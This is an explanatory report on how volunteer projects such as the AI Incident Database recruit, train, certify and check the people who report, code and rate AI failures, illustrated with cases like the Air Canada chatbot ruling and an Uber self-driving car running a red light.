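# Volunteer evaluation and public reporting of AI failures: how contributors are recruited, trained, certified and checked

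## What volunteers do and what it means for them to be reliable

In volunteer evaluation of artificial intelligence, unpaid members of the public help to record, classify and judge the failures of AI systems. Some send in accounts of failures, such as a chatbot that gave bad advice or a self-driving car that ran a red light. Others sort those accounts into categories or rate an AI system's output. The researcher Sean McGregor began building a public archive of such failures, the AI Incident Database, in 2018. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents in the database, documented in over 3,000 reports. Paid editors and professional researchers often work alongside the volunteers, and evidence about one group may not apply to the other.

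### From a news story to a database record

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt of British Columbia needed a flight to his grandmother's funeral. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could pay the full fare and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. According to the BBC's *Airline held liable for its chatbot giving passenger bad advice* (2024), the airline later said that the chatbot was wrong and that passengers had to apply before they flew. Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal and won in February 2024. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 639*.

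Anyone may submit a report to the database, including a reader of one of the news stories. That reader must first decide whether an airline's wrong answer is worth reporting. On the AI Incident Database's *About* page, the organisers ask people to submit an event whenever they are in doubt. The reader then fills in a form. Copying the link, the headline and the author's name takes care but little judgement. Choosing a date is harder, because the story appeared in February 2024 and the harm happened in November 2022. A reader who enters the date of the story places the failure fifteen months late. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell contributors to use the date of the event wherever a source supports it. The reader could also submit only a link and leave the rest to the editors, but the editors say on the database's home page that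 they will process full submissions first.

An editor, who can accept, merge or rewrite records, now decides whether the story is about a new event or one already in the database. Incident 639 has six reports. Most are news accounts of the ruling, but someone judged that a 2025 story about insurers who had begun to cover losses from AI errors belonged there too. The editor also has to decide whether the AI system mattered, and Atherton and McGregor suggest asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

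The editor then writes a short description, and has to choose even which sum of money to report. The Register reported that the tribunal awarded Moffatt a total of CA$812.02, of which CA$650.88 was damages. An editor could defensibly use either figure. The English description gives the larger one, "in damages and court fees". The Japanese version, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 639*, gives "over $600" in damages and seems to translate an earlier wording.

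The last step is to assign a category. Incident 639 is classified as "false or misleading information", with the AI system as the cause and the harm as unintended. This classification came from a tool on the AI Incident Database's site, which sends each incident twice to Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, once to summarise and classify it and once to rate its severity. A person might have hesitated, because the list of categories also includes "lack of capability or robustness", and a chatbot that gets its own airline's refund rule wrong arguably lacks capability. People at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, classified nearly 300 of the database's incidents under CSET's own categories between June 2022 and June 2024, and then stopped.

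### Reporting, coding and rating

A reporter describes a failure, usually without any training, and the typical mistake is to leave something out. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to repair a fault they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, whether through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to free text. A report that "Claude" gave a dangerous answer may therefore be accurate but lack the details the developer needs to find the fault.

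A coder assigns reports to categories by following written rules. Coders seldom witness the failure and work from someone else's account. The mistake they are most likely to make is choosing the wrong category, and experts make it as well as beginners. For example, Incident 639 lists the Air Canada chatbot among the developers and deployers of the AI system, although Atherton and McGregor's current rules would generally put a product only under "implicated systems". A wrong code is harder to notice than a missing detail because it looks the same as a correct one, and it is included in every later count.

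A rater judges something an AI system has produced, for example by marking an answer safe or unsafe, or by choosing the better of two answers. The danger is that raters apply inconsistent standards. If two raters were asked whether the chatbot's advice to Moffatt was "safe", one might fail it because it was false and cost a customer money, while the other might pass it because nobody could come to physical harm. A single rater can also become stricter or more lenient over an afternoon. Often no document gives the correct rating, so the project has to supply a standard and check that raters keep to it.

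Projects combine these jobs in different ways. Incident databases collect accounts of harm that happened or nearly happened, and need both reporters and coders. Flaw-reporting sites pass problems to people who can fix them; FLARE-AI, a form built by Longpre and colleagues, can send one report to several developers and registries at once. At public testing events, participants try to make AI systems fail, usually within a set time and under common rules, and reviewers judge what they submit. Open rating platforms let visitors score or compare answers from AI systems, and the operators combine the results. In a survey of efforts to collect AI incidents, CSET found only two organisations actively gathering them through reports from citizens, journalists and watchdog groups.

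### Incident, flaw, hazard and near harm

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near harm. The harm need only be alleged because the editors of an incident database record what sources claim and do not judge whether the claims are true. Moffatt's overpayment is an AI incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose monitor gathers cases automatically from the news, also treats it as one because the chatbot's output led directly to a financial loss (*Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice*, 2024).

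A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that lets someone or something violate its safety, security or use policy, whether or not it has caused harm. For example, if a researcher finds a prompt that reliably gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, the chatbot has a flaw even if nobody else ever uses the prompt. Longpre and colleagues treat "flaw" as the broadest of these terms.

A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. An airline chatbot that misstates the refund rule on a live website is a hazard until a customer acts on the answer. The AI Incident Database calls such cases "issues". In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this second tier to hold a backlog of submissions that had failed the test for incidents but showed where AI might do harm. Paeth and colleagues expected to bring the database's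 "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the editors' guide of October 2026 still uses "issues".

Near harm is the hardest of the four to apply. It means that a chain of events could readily have ended in harm, but something outside the AI system prevented it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a bank employee who stops a victim from sending money to a fraudster using a cloned voice. They also describe a robot that moves dangerously. If a nearby worker cuts the power, the event is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because the built-in safeguard worked. A reporter who writes only that "the robot stopped in time" omits what stopped it, which the classification depends on.

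Other fields draw these lines differently. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* page explains that in aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, and a fire that burns someone is an accident. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a violation of policy, which leaves less room for near harm than the database's definition does. Two careful people can therefore disagree about whether something is an incident because they learned different definitions. McGregor (2026) wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the database's editors were still refining their own criteria after eight years.

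### Agreement and correctness

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different people give the same item the same code or rating. Validity is the degree to which a code or rating captures what it is meant to capture. Codes and ratings can easily be reliable without being valid.

On 14 December 2016, the day Uber launched its self-driving cars in San Francisco, one of them ran a red light. A taxi's dashboard camera filmed it, and Wired reported on the video in *Uber's Self-Driving Car Runs Red Light in San Francisco* (2016). Uber blamed human error and suspended the person who had been monitoring the car. Suppose two coders had reviewed the case that week and had to decide whether the technology was clearly linked to the bad outcome. Given Uber's explanation, both could well have answered "no", and they would have agreed perfectly whether or not that explanation was true.

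In February 2017 the New York Times, relying on two anonymous employees and internal documents, reported that the car had been driving itself. According to Fortune's summary (2017), the mapping software had failed to recognise at least six red lights. If that account is right, both coders were wrong, and comparing their answers could not have revealed the error because they shared a bad source. Two more cautious coders might have answered "maybe" because Uber had an interest in the explanation, and they would have agreed just as well while being closer to the truth.

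The date in the AI Incident Database's record of this event, *Incident 8*, also looks wrong. The record gives 15 August 2014, more than two years before the drive described in the news reports. Any two coders who copied the date from the record would agree exactly, even if it is wrong.

Disagreement between coders is more informative than agreement. When a question has one right answer and two coders differ, at least one of them is wrong, so low reliability limits how valid the codes can be. Coders who agree may still both be wrong, because they relied on the same source or misread the rules in the same way. They will also sometimes match by luck, which is why researchers use measures such as Cohen's kappa that correct for chance.

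Coders sometimes disagree because the question is unclear. If a form has a box marked "damages", one coder may enter CA$650.88 for the Air Canada case and another CA$812.02, and the remedy is to define the box. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's coders but did not remove it, partly because coders brought different cultural and personal experience to the work. When two raters disagree about whether an answer is offensive, it may not be clear that one of them has to be wrong.

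### Four ways of controlling the work

A coding manual is the written set of definitions, decision rules and examples that coders apply. It is mostly useful for ambiguous cases. In CSET's manual, which the AI Incident Database publishes on its *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, a lost limb and a scraped elbow count as one injury each. Another rule separates AI that can act on physical objects from AI that is only built into one, such as a camera that records only when it detects a dog. Without these rules, coders would decide such cases for themselves, and their answers could differ even though each would probably be reasonable.

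A control item is one whose answer the organisers have already settled. They mix it in with ordinary work, or put it in a test, and compare the contributor's answer with theirs. The check is unreliable if the settled answer is wrong. If someone had made the Uber case into a control item in December 2016, using the company's explanation as the answer, the test would have penalised the one coder who suspected the software.

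In double coding, two people code the same item without seeing each other's answer, because a second coder who can see the first answer may simply go along with it. This doubles the labour but exposes slips and unclear rules that a single coder would miss. CSET had two people classify every incident independently, then added peer review and a random quality check before publication. It still asked readers to report any errors.

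Certification is permission to do a task, which a contributor earns by passing a stated test or building up a stated record. A project might let a newcomer code reports alone after they match the settled answers on 18 of 20 practice reports. The permission should cover only what the test covered, because someone who can reliably tell whether a robot was involved has not shown that they can judge how serious an injury was.

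Training and certification help reporters much less than they help coders. A reporter may contribute only once, and requiring an hour of instruction first would probably put them off. A clear form helps more, and an editor can still ask the reporter for a missing fact or find it in another report of the same event. Coders make the same kinds of decisions repeatedly. CSET's manual has more than fifty fields, including those for notes, so coding ten incidents involves more than 500 fields. If a coder misunderstands one rule, the same mistake enters every incident to which the rule applies. Coding more incidents will not average it out, and an analyst who later counts the records may mistake it for a pattern in how AI systems fail.

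## Recruiting contributors and dividing the work

A project can accept anyone, choose among applicants, or invite people whose experience it needs. Open submission brings in the most people, but the organisers learn how good a contributor is only once the work arrives. Selecting applicants lets the organisers judge people before they start, but leaves fewer contributors. Invitation can reach people who would never see a call for volunteers, such as a doctor whose clinic has just started using an AI note-taker, but it also tends to reach people the organisers already know.

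Open submission does not necessarily attract the general public. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, but the people thanked for submitting many incidents include two academic researchers, someone at Google and a person who started as a contractor to the Partnership on AI. The Partnership is a non-profit that helped launch the database. Most of these contributors probably came across AI failures through their jobs.

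Contributors need a range of experience because people look for the failures they can imagine. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate datasets for red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures. A practitioner's discipline affected whether they treated the job as open exploration or as classification. The same paper cites a study in which language models gave speakers of African-American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of Standard American English. A team with no speaker of African-American English might never try that comparison. The interviewees were professionals, but volunteers' training probably affects how they work too.

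### How public red-teaming exercises found their testers

In September and October 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an online exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. The organisers specifically encouraged security specialists, lawyers, ethicists, software engineers and policymakers to apply.

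Participants tried to get as many rule-breaking answers as they could from three language models. In one scenario, they tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner. In another, they tried to make a travel adviser invent facts or plan a nonsensical trip, and in the last, to make a film and television guide reveal spoilers. These tasks suited open recruitment because most adults can tell when an itinerary makes no sense. Kennedy and colleagues describe no training course, so preparation seems to have consisted mainly of the scenarios and their rules.

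No drop-out figure is reported, so 457 is the number of people who enrolled, and the number who tested anything may be lower. The gap could be large in an event that is free to join. Organisers who want to know whether open recruitment worked should publish how many people enrolled, how many made at least one attempt, and how many were still active at the end. Breaking these figures down by background would also help, since an exercise can enrol a varied group and still receive most of its attempts from security specialists.

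Humane Intelligence and an unnamed US government partner then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers in the online exercise for an event at a security conference that October. The testers worked in two teams and tested office software from four companies, including tools that generate video or answer questions about documents. They looked for failures in six categories of risk and assessed whether NIST's list of risks was a useful guide to testing.

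This was a cheap way to find capable testers, but the second event needed more than skill at extracting spoilers. The online task rewarded participants for finding as many failures as possible, so their scores probably reflected spare time as well as skill. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom worked for the organisations that ran the exercises, say that the chosen testers came from a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines, but they give no breakdown.

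Later in 2024, Humane Intelligence worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on an exercise to find bias that depends on language and culture. It covered nine countries and their languages and took place partly online and partly in person. Testers who know when a phrase is insulting in their own language bring knowledge to this work that several hundred more English speakers could not.

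### From submitter to editor

The AI Incident Database recruits more slowly. In *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, May 2023), four of the database's editors, two volunteers and two staff members, explained how they had joined. Daniel Atherton was already tracking AI incidents with a colleague, Patrick Hall, who suggested that he coordinate with the database. Kate Perkins read a Wired article about the project in June 2021, wrote to McGregor and immediately began submitting reports. She became an editor 17 months later.

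Khoa Lam, one of the two staff members, got to know the collection by building an interactive timeline of it, then applied when the project advertised for an editor. Janet Schwartz, the other, had met McGregor through a friend and asked to join. She came from information technology and had, in her words, "only a layman's understanding" of AI.

According to the same post, half of the active editors (about two people) had earned their positions by submitting many good incidents. Readers could do the same by regularly submitting work that met the full editorial standard, then asking to join or waiting for an invitation. This method has a clear advantage over an interview because the existing editors see how a candidate handles awkward cases before giving them any authority. However, a candidate may work unpaid for a year or more first, which favours people with free time or a sympathetic employer.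 Personal contact also helped, since three of the four editors had dealt with McGregor or Hall before taking the role.

When asked what was hardest, the editors mostly described research. Atherton found it hard to establish the order of events, who deployed the system, and who was harmed. An article may describe one victim in detail and mention others only in passing. Perkins spent time looking for the date harm first occurred and the system's developer. Schwartz had trouble with reports that covered only part of a larger story, so she looked for related articles.

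Lam's main difficulty was deciding whether something was an incident at all. In one case he found especially interesting, a New York detective had a blurred image of a suspect who resembled the actor Woody Harrelson. The detective reportedly ran Harrelson's photograph through a facial recognition system instead, and the search led to an arrest. The software may have worked exactly as designed. Even if the submitter copies every detail correctly, an editor still has to decide whether the software was implicated in the harm.

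Perkins pointed out that a full submission leaves the editor with less to do. This suggests that submitters could copy the source and do the first research, while editors decide what the event is. The work can also be divided by how easily someone can undo a mistake. In their current guide, Atherton and McGregor tell contributors who are unsure whether an event is already in the database to preserve the report and ask for editorial review rather than guess. They reserve for editors the tool that merges two entries for the same company, person or system, because nobody can reverse a merge through the ordinary interface. If a newcomer mistypes an author's name, somebody else can fix it in a minute, but wrongly merging two companies with similar names would affect every incident involving either company.

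The database is short of editors, so more submitters will not help it. Its organisers name eight people, at CSET and the University of California, Irvine, who have collected large numbers of incidents that have yet to be entered. The editorial team has shrunk. The organisers now list Atherton and McGregor as incident editors, and Lam and Perkins as former ones. On the project's blog, Schwartz and Lam signed most of the regular incident summaries until mid-2023, Schwartz signed those for early 2024, and Atherton has signed every one since April 2024. McGregor named only Atherton when he credited the editing team in his May talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026).

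Over the same period the collection grew from about 500 incidents to probably somewhat fewer than 1,697. That was the number of the latest entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page in September 2026, but editors retire a number when they merge duplicates.

It is harder to establish why people left than when they left. One plausible reason is that the work never ends, as Paeth and colleagues expect never to reach a finished state. Another is poor support. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who made decisions about datasets often had little recognition, little institutional backing and no shared criteria. Those studies concerned practitioners, and volunteers have even less reason to stay. People who start because the subject overlaps with their job may also stop when they change jobs. A project can test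 these explanations with little effort by recording the date of each person's last contribution and asking people why they stopped.

### When a few people do most of the work

In 2024 Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 named submitters, who had helped to supply more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites, an average of about 34 reports each. The database's leaderboard for July 2026 suggests a less broad effort than those figures do.

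| Credited submitter | New incidents | Reports added to existing incidents | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Atherton | 902 | 1,011 | 3,336 |
| Anonymous | 156 | 244 | 934 |
| Khoa Lam | 93 | 230 | 417 |

McGregor had counted 6,173 reports two months earlier. Atherton's 3,336 would be 54% of that total, but the collection had grown by July, so his true share was somewhat lower. Atherton, who is also the collection's lead editor, therefore submitted roughly half of its reports. Unless somebody else reviews an entry, he may find the story, decide that it qualifies and write the description.

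The database would be much smaller without Atherton, but it is a mistake to treat a count of its entries as a fact about AI. Between May and July 2026, for example, the editors added 148 incidents, at least 15 of which concerned Kosovo. Atherton explained in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election had led him to read the local press and then work backwards through older coverage. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

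The effect on the totals is considerable. Atherton grouped the 148 incidents by theme, and political influence came second with 25, just behind scams with 27. Fourteen of the 25 were about Kosovo. Without them, the category falls to joint sixth with 11, also behind errors in legal and other formal records, robots and vehicles, sexual imagery, and privacy. Removing all 14 probably goes too far, because some of the election stories would have reached the database anyway. But an analyst who used these totals to call political manipulation the second most common AI harm of that summer would be relying largely on one editor's choice of reading.

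Atherton's search also recovered incidents that media outside Kosovo had mostly ignored. If a project forbade such searches, international press coverage would shape its collection instead, and the collection would be no more neutral. It is better to let contributors follow their interests and note in each entry how they found the incident, so that analysts can separate the results of deliberate searches from ordinary submissions.

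The simplest measure of concentration is the share of records that came from the five most active contributors, which should be published beside any count. For the AI Incident Database, this share must be close to 60% or higher, because Atherton and Lam alone account for about that much. "Anonymous" should not count as one of the five, since the label may cover one person or hundreds. Anyone who calculates a share also needs to say which leaderboard column they used, because the first two columns do not add up to the last.

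A project should report its largest individual share beside its top-five share, because the top-five share doesn't show how much the project depends on one person. Suppose two projects each hold 1,000 records, 500 of them from the top five contributors. In the first, each of the five sent in 100 records. In the second, one person sent in 480 and the other four sent in five each. The top-five share is 50% in both, but only the second project depends on a single person's habits. Analysts should also calculate both shares separately for any category or period they want to discuss, because someone who contributed a tenth of the whole database may have supplied nearly everything about one country.

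The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page already lists a leaderboard and a day-by-day calendar of submissions by contributor, so an outsider could do most of this. An analyst should then repeat the main count without the most active contributor and check whether the conclusion still holds. The analyst could also look for the same pattern in a collection that other people maintain. Paeth and colleagues mention AIAAIC, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository, which covers similar public reports by different methods. Agreement between the two would be only partly reassuring, because both rely on public reports.

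### Distress, credit and pay

Nearly one in six of the 148 incidents that Atherton summarised involved either synthetic sexual imagery, including alleged images of child abuse (12 incidents), or chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers (11 incidents). Atherton and McGregor ask contributors to enter the full text of each article and to check any automatic copy against the original, so contributors cannot just skim these stories. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the team had perhaps read more about the bad things associated with AI than anyone else on earth.

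These figures measure exposure, but it is unclear how much that exposure affects people. When asked in 2023 for an interesting incident, Perkins described one that had stayed with her, in which an automated system dismissed an Italian delivery rider for failing to complete an order after he had died in a crash while delivering it. With very little effort, organisers can label disturbing material before anyone opens it, let contributors decline whole categories without giving a reason, and avoid sending every such case to the same person, though the last is nearly impossible with one or two editors.

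Public credit is the easiest reward for a volunteer project to give. The AI Incident Database awards medals to its top submitters and names people who have sent in many incidents or contributed more than one change to its software. But a leaderboard that counts reports gives as much credit for finding a fifth article about a famous case as for spending an evening establishing who was harmed in an obscure one. Crediting people for research, corrections and reviews would encourage the work that the editors found hardest. Contributors should also be able to refuse credit, because some prefer not to be named. "Anonymous" comes second in every column of the database's leaderboard, and Kennedy and colleagues thanked participants who had chosen to remain anonymous.

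The case for paying editors is stronger than the case for paying submitters. A submitter can send in one report and leave without much harm, but somebody has to process the queue every week, including the distressing reports. Pay would also open the job to people who cannot afford a long unpaid apprenticeship. Paying by the record would be a mistake, because it would reward speed when the difficult cases take the longest. The database's history cannot show whether paid editors are more accurate than volunteers, because staff and volunteers edited the same collection side by side.

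In January 2026 McGregor wrote in *Funding the AIID* that the project had collected and manually annotated more than 5,000 reports on a tight budget, and he put entering and labelling incidents first on his list of things to fund. He thought philanthropic grants were poorly suited to routine maintenance and hoped for sponsorship from companies that sell help with governance, risk and compliance. In return, sponsors would get direct input into how the database develops. This may be a reasonable way to keep the database going, but these companies have a commercial interest in how AI harms appear to their customers. A project that accepts this sponsorship should state publicly that sponsors have no say in which incidents the editors admit or how the editors describe them.

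## Writing the coding manual

When editors publish their rules, it is easier to check a promise that sponsors have no say in the records. Atherton and McGregor issued the second version of the AI Incident Database's rules on 1 October 2026. They wrote the rules for editors, but the rules also work as a coding manual because they break the question "is this an AI incident?" into smaller ones that two people can answer separately before comparing their answers. The rules are defaults, so an editor may depart from one when following it would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence. The editor should leave a short note if the departure affects something important, such as the date.

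### Five decisions about each report

An editor first looks for a specific event: what happened, to whom and in what setting. Forecasts, trends and general criticism do not qualify. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* gives three headlines that failed this test. One announced a Chinese AI "prosecutor", which had not yet harmed anyone. Another warned about deepfakes in online relationships without describing a case. The third reported that small changes to street signs could fool machine-learning software, but nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

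The editor then asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, apply a similar test to two crashes. They do not count a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 as AI harm, because the cause was that staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. They do count the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its software struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. Harm can also depend on software that did not malfunction, as in Lam's New York case, where the police would probably not have made the arrest without the facial recognition search.

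The editor also needs to find harm or near harm. Atherton and McGregor set a low threshold. A court filing that someone had to correct or an unjustified account suspension can qualify. A chatbot outage does not qualify merely because it affects thousands of people, but it would if it interrupted emergency care. They exclude ordinary inconvenience without saying where it ends, so two careful editors could disagree about an account suspension that lasted an hour.

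Before creating a record, the editor searches the database for the same event under other spellings, place names, case names and system names. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice belongs in the existing record. If the event is new, the editor creates an incident record.

Finally, the editor decides how much the sources establish. While a lawsuit is pending, the editor can write only that the wrongdoing allegedly happened. If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, the editor can state the finding directly, but if the company settles without admitting anything, the editor must still call the wrongdoing alleged. A company's admission establishes only what it admitted. For example, an editor in December 2016 could have written that Uber blamed human error for its car running the red light, but not that human error was the cause.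 Editors also must not guess which company built a system from its style or from a law firm's list of clients.

### Four hard cases

If Moffatt had ignored the wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot, Atherton and McGregor would usually call this an issue or a product error. They draw no firm line between the two, even though the database collects issues and not ordinary product errors. A project could reasonably record a fault as an issue if it is likely to recur, such as a chatbot misstating the refund rule to every customer, and ignore one-off errors.

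"Nobody relied on it" can also be hard to establish. If Moffatt had been about to pay when an airline employee corrected the advice, he would already have begun to rely on it, and the event would look much more like near harm. The line is clearer for court filings. An invented citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft is normally a product error or an issue. Once the lawyer files it, it is an incident, dated to the day of filing.

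A voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops counts as near harm if a source documents both the attempted transfer and the intervention. The editor also needs evidence that the fraudster cloned a voice, since the victim may have only assumed it. If the victim had already sent one payment before the employee stepped in, there was also an actual financial loss, which a coder who records only near harm would miss. The guide does not cover transfers that the bank's own fraud software blocks, but these should probably count as near harm too, because that software is not a safeguard built into the voice-cloning tool.

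Only an outside intervention counts toward near harm, so a robot that shuts itself down usually does not qualify. But Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and workflows, which makes it unclear who is outside the system. If a factory pays someone to stand beside the stop button, that person is arguably part of the system, and cutting the power is a safeguard working as designed. The same question arises whenever a safety driver brakes for a self-driving car. A project that codes many vehicle reports needs an explicit rule about such people, because the choice of rule could considerably change its count of near harms.

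A lawsuit about a recorded event is usually another report of that event, even if it names more victims, and the incident keeps its original date. But if a second passenger sued Air Canada over the same mistake by the same chatbot, that passenger's harm would be a separate event. The database would normally treat it as a "variant", a distinct incident involving the same system and substantially similar causes and harms. A lawsuit can also reveal an event that nobody had recorded, and the editor should then give the new incident the event's date where possible. If a lawyer in any of these lawsuits filed AI-invented citations, the filing would be a new incident.

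### When the facts do not fit the form

Paeth and colleagues describe four patterns that cause trouble even when editors know the rules. The first is an unclear date. For example, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care.

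In such cases, editors following the current guide use the first available date from a ranked list: the event, the earliest harm, the earliest identifiable act in a series, a lawsuit or investigation, the first public report, and the publication date of the main source. CSET's manual handles uncertainty better because analysts can tell known dates from estimates. According to the AI Incident Database's page on the scheme, coders enter the year, month and day separately, leave the day blank if they don't know it, and state whether they estimated the date.

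Coders cannot use a ranked list of dates to decide how many incidents the Dutch case contains. Counting every family separately would add thousands of incidents to the database from one government programme, while counting the whole scandal as one incident would give it the same weight in a simple count as one person's suspended account. The count is not meaningful by itself either way, so a manual should also have a field for the number of people harmed.

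Repeated events are also hard to record separately. Investigators may group more than a dozen car crashes together without giving the details an editor needs to separate them. A popular chatbot that rarely invents facts can still mislead thousands of people because so many use it. Variants were meant to deal with this, and McGregor, Paeth and Lam hoped they would also supply large sets of examples for safety testing. However, an editor can't record an event as a variant without knowing which system was involved. When the system is unknown in either event, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the two as related incidents.

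They also allow a disinformation campaign to be recorded as one incident and a particular deepfake within it as another, if the deepfake has its own date, target or consequences. This makes both easier to find, but anyone who adds up the records will count the deepfake twice.

Some harm is spread so thinly over a society that no single victim stands out. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Incident 348, in which YouTube allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed, but the combined effect on public debate could be serious. In 2024 the database's policy was to include such cases. Under the 2026 guide, studies that report a pattern without identifiable events go in the "issues" collection, so an editor who first saw the YouTube case today might well put it there.

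The last pattern is missing information. Sometimes a company has the facts but will not publish them. In other cases nobody has them, because the system kept no adequate logs or someone destroyed the logs, and even compulsory reporting would not fill those gaps. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system, so coders who disagree about it may both be reasoning well.

### CSET's scheme and Goals, Methods and Failures

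Hoffmann and Frase designed CSET's scheme to find out what harm occurred. They separate tangible harm, which another person could observe and verify (a broken arm, lost income), from intangible harm, which generally cannot be observed directly (discrimination, psychological harm). The Dutch scandal involved both, because families lost money and the system treated a second nationality as a sign of risk.

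The distinction is useful because coders disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one case from October 2020, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, so viewers missed the game. Some people would call this only a disappointment, while others might say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. Hoffmann and Frase give no agreement figures, but they report that coders identified death most consistently.

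CSET published its annotation guide, dated 25 July 2023, with its reasons for recording each field. The coder first answers eight questions about the setting, such as whether the AI could act on physical objects and whether the event was a controlled test, and uses the answers to judge whether harm could be expected there. The coder then decides whether tangible harm occurred, without yet considering AI's role. Separate questions cover whether an AI system was involved, whether its behaviour can be clearly linked to the outcome, and whether someone could in principle identify who or what was harmed. The coder combines these answers into an overall level of tangible harm, then works through similar questions about intangible harm. The remaining fields cover details such as the date, the place, the number of injuries and the type of AI.

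Asking separate questions about the injury, the presence of AI and the link between them takes longer than asking "was this AI harm?", but when two coders reach different overall levels, the organisers can see which questions they disagreed on. Most of the questions also allow "maybe". For discrimination, coders may answer "yes" only when there is clear evidence, and must not infer it from what they would expect.

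The published wording contains some mistakes that a pilot should catch. One field records whether developers tested the system in operational conditions, but its definition says to answer both "yes" and "no" if the test took place in controlled conditions. Somebody probably copied the text from the neighbouring field and forgot to change a phrase. For the type of data the AI used, the manual suggests "unclear" as an entry but also instructs coders to leave the field blank if they are still unsure, so two equally unsure coders could both follow the manual and enter different answers.

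CSET's definition of a near miss also differs from the database's definition of near harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light, CSET records a near miss when a pedestrian jumps clear, but only an issue when nobody is near the junction. Paeth and colleagues give Uber's cars running red lights as an example of near harm without mentioning whether anyone was in the way. When the two sets of labels are combined, the same drive can therefore count as near harm in the database but only as an issue under CSET's definition.

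The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme is for finding out why a system failed. Nikiforos Pittaras and McGregor designed it to connect what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically. The coder marks each entry as "known" or "potential", copies the relevant passage from the report and explains the choice. For the Air Canada chatbot, a coder could mark the goal of answering customers' questions as known. If no source described the underlying software, the coder could list a language model only as a potential method and invented information only as a potential cause. Other editors could upgrade these entries if better evidence appeared.

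GMF's "potential" is more informative than CSET's "maybe" because a coder who marks a cause as potential has named a particular explanation and given a reason for it. "Maybe" could mean almost anything from "probably" to "I don't know". CSET provides fields for notes but requires an explanation only in certain cases. However, GMF coders need enough technical knowledge to propose plausible causes, and many volunteers lack it. GMF also fits poorly when the technology worked as intended, as in many deepfake scams. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, coders had applied CSET's scheme to 214 incidents and GMF to 188.

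A volunteer project could use CSET's separate questions about harm and record a passage and a reason, as GMF does, but it would still have to choose its own categories. CSET's coders recorded only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content, discrimination and violations of rights. They left privacy and psychological harm for possible later editions. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the database's reports, uses ten categories based on CSET's and adds three, including psychological harm. If a project started from CSET's list and found little psychological harm, the result would mostly reflect the list's lack of a category for it.

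### From first draft to frozen version

The best starting point for a manual is a set of real reports, because awkward cases are hard to imagine in advance. CSET coded about 100 incidents over a year before it produced the framework that Hoffmann and Frase describe. They advise others to begin by reviewing the data and deciding what they want to learn from it. For each category, the draft should have a definition, a clear example, an example that nearly qualifies, and a rule for missing information. A good test, from the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), is whether the definitions are clear enough to settle disputes about classification.

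To pilot the manual, at least two people similar to the eventual coders should independently code the same sample of reports. If the people who wrote the manual pilot it themselves, they will fill its gaps from memory without noticing. The sample should include many borderline and unusual reports, even if these are rare in the full collection, because almost any manual will look good on easy cases.

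The most useful product of a pilot is a list of disagreements, with the passage each coder relied on and the reason for each answer. The organisers can then sort the disagreements by cause. If a coder overlooked a sentence in the report, the remedy is a reminder or a better form. If two rules contradict each other, as in CSET's question about operational tests, someone needs to rewrite one. If the report lacks the answer, coders need a way to record that. Sometimes coders understand both the report and the rules but still disagree on a matter of judgement, such as whether an embarrassed referee was harmed.

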